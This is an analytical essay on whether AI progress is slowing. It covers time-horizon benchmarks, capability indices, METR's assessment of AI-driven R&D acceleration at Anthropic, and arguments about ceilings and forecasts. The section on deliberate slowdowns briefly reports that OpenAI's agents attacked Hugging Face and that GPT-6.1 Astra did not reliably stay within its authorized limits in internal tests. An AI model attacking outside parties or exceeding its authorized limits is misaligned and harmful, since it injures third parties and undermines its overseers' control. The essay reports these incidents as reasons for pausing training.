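Flawed assignments distort the 80% length more than the 50% length. Suppose one assignment in ten is impossible as written. To succeed at 80% of all assignments, an agent has to solve 89% of the possible ones. If success falls with length as gradually as OpenAI's October figures suggest, this cuts the measured 80% length to about a third of what it would otherwise be, while the 50% length falls by less than 30%. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says its uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions. One could argue that he shouldn't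 adjust for ambiguous requests at all, since a good colleague would ask what was meant.

Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect. If the program that reads the records mistakes some two-hour tasks for ten-minute ones, agents will seem to fail at short tasks more often than they do. This lowers the 80% figure most, because that figure depends on a low failure rate among short tasks.

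### A fixed gap or a growing one

If real work always trailed the benchmarks by the same factor, the gap would only delay progress. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would make up a factor of 33 in about 18 months and a factor of 100 in two years. A growing gap would be more serious, because test results would become a worse and worse guide to useful ability. Naam claims that this is happening. He finds that the length of task that agents handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implies.

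OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. Treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints) and drawing METR's kind of curve through them gives the last two rows of this table:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
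| Calculated length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50%, the length grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its original seven, so the gap widened a little while agents kept improving quickly. At 80%, the length hardly grew, as Naam says.

The 80% row is much less certain than the 50% row, because it depends on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those OpenAI reported on. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the length at 80% would have been 24 minutes, while the length at 50% would have changed by only about six minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore partly luck. But his estimate, which is based on a longer series of OpenAI's data, also points to slow growth at 80%.

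A slow rise at 80% has at least two possible explanations. Agents may be learning to complete long tasks some of the time without becoming more dependable on short ones, which would support Marcus. Or most of the remaining failures on short tasks may come from bad instructions, broken tools and mistakes in the records, which a better model can't do much about. In that case the 80% figure would barely rise however good the models became, and we could learn little from it about their limits.

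As agents improved, researchers also gave them longer and higher-level tasks, OpenAI observed in September. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this change. A three-hour task in October may be vaguer or harder than one in March, in which case the success rates would understate the improvement. But researchers also learn which tasks agents do well and give them more of those. OpenAI warned, according to Infobae, that changes in what people delegate may account for some of the measured gain. Nobody has published an estimate of which effect is larger.

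OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same sample of real assignments, including flawed ones. If the success rate on short assignments stayed flat for several generations, its researchers could read the failures to find out whether the model or the assignment was at fault. The same test would show whether the 25% for inference code is a lasting weakness or an early result on a kind of work that agents took up late.

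## Whether overall progress is slowing

Agents' progress on OpenAI's own assignments looks fast at a 50% success rate but slow at 80%. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. Judging progress in deep learning as a whole requires a measure that covers more subjects and can still track progress after individual tests saturate. The usual measure is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

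### How many tests become one scale

Averaging the percentages doesn't work, because developers run their models on different tests and the tests differ in difficulty. An index instead treats each benchmark as an exam of unknown difficulty and each model as a candidate of unknown ability. The standard formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. A program adjusts all these values until the formula reproduces the known scores as closely as possible. Two models can have no test in common and still get comparable scores, provided that other models link their tests together.

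The table uses two invented benchmarks, with difficulties of 140 and 160 and a set to 0.15.

| Model's ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 18% | 1% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 82% | 18% |
| 160 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 82% |

Ability rises by 10 points in every row, but scores on the easier test rise by 32, 32, 13 and 4 percentage points. Someone who follows only that test may conclude that progress is ending, while someone who follows only the harder test sees progress speed up sharply. The index avoids both mistakes as long as it includes some tests that are neither trivial nor impossible for the best models.

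### What a straight line on the index means

The points on Epoch AI's scale have no natural size. Epoch AI sets the scale partly by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. It then treats the points as equal steps by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. Under a different assumption, results that now form a straight line could curve upwards or downwards.

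Equal steps on the index needn't be equally useful either. Each five-point gain has come with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a steady 15 points a year would be linear growth on the index but would multiply the time horizon by eight every year. Customers may not notice either trend. If a company can use an agent only once it makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand, years of steady improvement bring it no benefit until an ordinary model release meets that threshold and changes its business.

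An index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If most of them test mathematics and programming, it will rise steadily even if models stop improving at everything else. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models could beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

Revenue is a rough measure of how useful AI models are. In his spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The price of renting computing power, which usually falls by around 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Customers were evidently finding more uses for the models, although revenue also grows when people discover what existing models can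 do.

### Two indices, two trends

The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 9 points a year in the first period and 14 in the second. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to early 2024, the same year that reports appeared of pre-training reaching a limit. From GPT-5 to Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. The public record therefore shows no slowdown, and little sign of a further speed-up after 2024.

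Anthropic keeps its own version, usually called AECI, which probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two versions differ, but his best guess was that Anthropic's gives more weight to programming and multi-step agent tasks, while high-end mathematics drives more of the rise in Epoch AI's. On Anthropic's version, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months.

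Anthropic fitted this record with two straight lines joined at a break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Neither factor was a safe basis for a forecast, because the second line was fitted to very few models and one strong release could make it much steeper.

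Todd considered four explanations for the jump. The jump might be a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not repeat every few months; Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model. Models might have become better at planning and correcting errors in general, which would help on long tasks of every kind. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were improving models much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible and could not rule out the others.

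### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff with access to internal information at Anthropic examined whether the company's progress had sped up and how much AI had contributed. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's extracts from the assessment, the staff could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, staffing, spending on agents, and surveys of employees. They also interviewed about 15 key people, with some sensitive topics excluded.

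METR estimated that Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, as in Anthropic's own fit, the later rate is about 29 points a year. METR also judged a year of recent progress comparable to the two years of progress from October 2023 to October 2025, in a passage of its assessment quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

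Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the code names of these unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz observes that, with only public models to go on, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

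The confidence interval accounts for the scatter of the scores but not for the choices made in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that reasonable alternative choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's own index may have understated its earlier models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including their models hides some of Anthropic's progress.

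METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though only on "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3 times the earlier rate. Most, but not all, of those who worked on the assessment shared this overall view. Their disagreement matters less to whether progress is slowing, since even 1.3 times the earlier rate would be a speedup.

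### How much AI speeds up the research

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute kept growing, but METR found that it grew no faster than before. This weakens one of Todd's two favoured explanations, at least for the period as a whole.

Its tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI supplied about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Employees told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant. AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though there were signs this might soon change.

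The people who use these tools report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and finishing some tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company move 12 times as fast.

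In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The two gains can differ because an assistant may speed up work that has little value, such as writing a report that nobody needs.

Others have tried to infer productivity from output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, finds that if the new code was as good and as compact as the old, coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. That assumption about the code is doubtful, because agents can produce long code with little effort and people have less reason to keep it short.

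Gains in productivity also don't speed up progress by the same amount, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and faster programming doesn't supply it. In spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI had raised the productivity of labour at Anthropic about 1.6-fold, which Todd estimated would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff had put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at fourfold, and the company estimated that even a gain of that size would less than double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged such a large gain very unlikely.

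These numbers fit a simple rule in which the pace rises as productivity to the power of 0.39:

| Gain in productivity | Gain in the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 2.6 times |

By this rule, productivity would have to rise fourfold to produce the factor of about 1.7 that METR's estimate attributes to AI. So if METR is right, the staff's spring estimate may have come true by autumn, or the bottleneck may be looser than Todd assumed. The exponent comes from a single pair of numbers, so it shows only how much gains in productivity and progress can differ.

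### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

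Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing what drove the speed-up could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are believable, but they would also apply if the evidence were weak.

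Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it could gain from a reputation for rapid progress. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving abilities and researching safety.

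Anthropic's earlier public statements, however, had understated the speed-up from AI. In its August risk report, the company described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company thought it plausible that the speed-up had passed twofold, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

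The measurement would have two weaknesses even if the full report were public. First, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the estimate for its newest models depends on the few tests that still separate them. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the wider difficulty in the title of METR's later update, which describes capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Second, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

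METR also listed reasons it might have underestimated the change. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again very recently, and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### The argument that limits are close

Five days after METR's assessment, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published a gloomier account. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member 2026 panel. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports the panel's argument that larger models trained on more data brought the main advances of the past five years, but that new high-quality data is running short and computing power for the best models costs too much.

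The panel expects developers to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. This is a forecast about which methods will bring the next gains, and it is compatible with steady progress overall. Reasoning models are already an example of this shift. The panel would be predicting a plateau only if it also expected the new methods to bring smaller gains than the ones they replace.

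METR came close to contradicting the panel on data and computing power. It saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in. The forecast also covers only a year, and chips, money and text could all last through 2027 and still run short in 2029.

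The AI100 panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", because it found no effect in national economic statistics or in companies' returns. This suggests a gap between test scores and useful work. Poor returns could also slow technical progress indirectly, if investors stopped funding larger training runs. But they are not evidence that the models have stopped improving, and AI companies' revenue is growing rapidly as customers buy more.

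Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the index gains 15 points, each point takes about 11% more computing power than the last. Steady gains on the index can therefore depend on fivefold annual growth in computing power, which cannot continue forever. If that growth fell to 2.5-fold a year and each point still took 11% more, the index would gain between 8 and 9 points a year, close to its pace before 2024.

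AI's help with research could offset this if it became strong enough. Naam thinks it is too weak, and that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified example, suppose each unit of improvement helps researchers make a further g units, which then lead to g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − g). At g = 1, the total grows without limit and progress sustains itself. Naam's estimate corresponds to a g of 0.1 to 0.2, which gives a total of only 1.1 to 1.25 units, including the first.

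Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment, and said in a section heading that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's evidence from unreleased models counts against that claim. It counts less against his estimate of the feedback, since AI could double the pace of progress once without setting off a chain reaction. Although Naam argues against the runaway scenario, he does not predict a plateau. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology".

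METR started with a similar view about inputs. Because returns diminish and progress depends on computing power, it expected a marked acceleration to require a remarkable increase in some other input. It concluded that this input was probably AI labour. For Anthropic's pace to keep rising, AI's usefulness to researchers would have to grow fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of each further gain.

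### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

Neither a straight line nor an acceleration proves that no ceiling exists. The simplest model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, the standard form of the S-curve:

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

Here y is the current level, K is the ceiling, and r is the initial growth rate. When y is a tenth of K, the growth rate is still 90% of r. The table assumes that the quantity initially doubles every 3.6 months, the reported pace of METR's time horizons.

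| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth compared with the start | Months since the 10% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0 |
| 25% | 75% | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 11 |
| 75% | 25% | 17 |
| 90% | 10% | 23 |

An observer could notice the ceiling at the 10% mark only by distinguishing a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of 4.0. METR's data are far too noisy for that, as the very wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. Yet within a year, growth would have fallen to half its initial rate. It is also hard to tell today whether the ceiling is ten or a hundred times the present level, because growth would be at 90% of its initial rate in the first case and 99% in the second. When a series is still rising steeply, small changes in the data can greatly change the ceiling estimated by a logistic fit.

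Researchers fitted S-curves to reinforcement learning data, but a law with no plateau matched about as well. Such fits also can't locate a ceiling for the whole field, because each covers one model and one training method, and developers keep changing both.

The time horizon may not have a ceiling of this kind, because a task can always be made longer. Extrapolating a smooth curve is therefore a weak argument for either side. Someone arguing that a plateau is coming has to identify the limiting resource, estimate how much of it is left, and show that developers can't replace it.

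### Slowing down on purpose

A company can also slow down by choice. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused more of its training and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. That month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

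If such pauses became longer or more common, release dates would spread out and the best public scores would stay flat for months. This would look like a plateau on a chart but would not meet the definition, which requires a slowdown despite continued effort. The pauses of 2026 seem to have been too short to clearly affect Epoch AI's index, and by November OpenAI was describing how its researchers had developed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

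A developer whose new model disappointed could also hold it back and cite safety to protect its reputation. Outsiders can't tell from public releases alone whether a model was withheld for safety or because it disappointed. They would need to know whether unreleased models were still improving and how much computing power went into them, which is the kind of information Anthropic gave METR.

### What forecasters expect, and their record

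Few forecasters who study these trends expect a stall soon. In spring, Todd thought that existing trends would probably lead to something like artificial general intelligence in three to four years, even without accelerating. After METR's assessment, he extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would be leading most of the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last parts of the work are no harder to automate than the first.

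People who use AI at work expected more modest growth. METR's May survey asked participants, in the same words for each date, how much AI multiplied the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. By their estimates, the multiplier rose by 54% in the first year and will rise by 25% in the second, so they expected growth to slow.

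Recent forecasts of slower progress have mostly been inaccurate. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt expected Anthropic to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, but this slowdown has not appeared so far. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

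Forecasts of very fast progress have missed too. Todd projected from Anthropic's index that Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, but METR's chart later showed four. Four hours was still a large jump from the one hour he gave for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz reads the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic as several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, while Naam finds that the scenario overestimates the length of the tasks agents complete reliably in real research by a factor of more than 100. Both could be correct, because Mowshowitz's comparison concerns how quickly a company improves its models on benchmarks, while Naam's concerns how long those models can work before someone has to step in.
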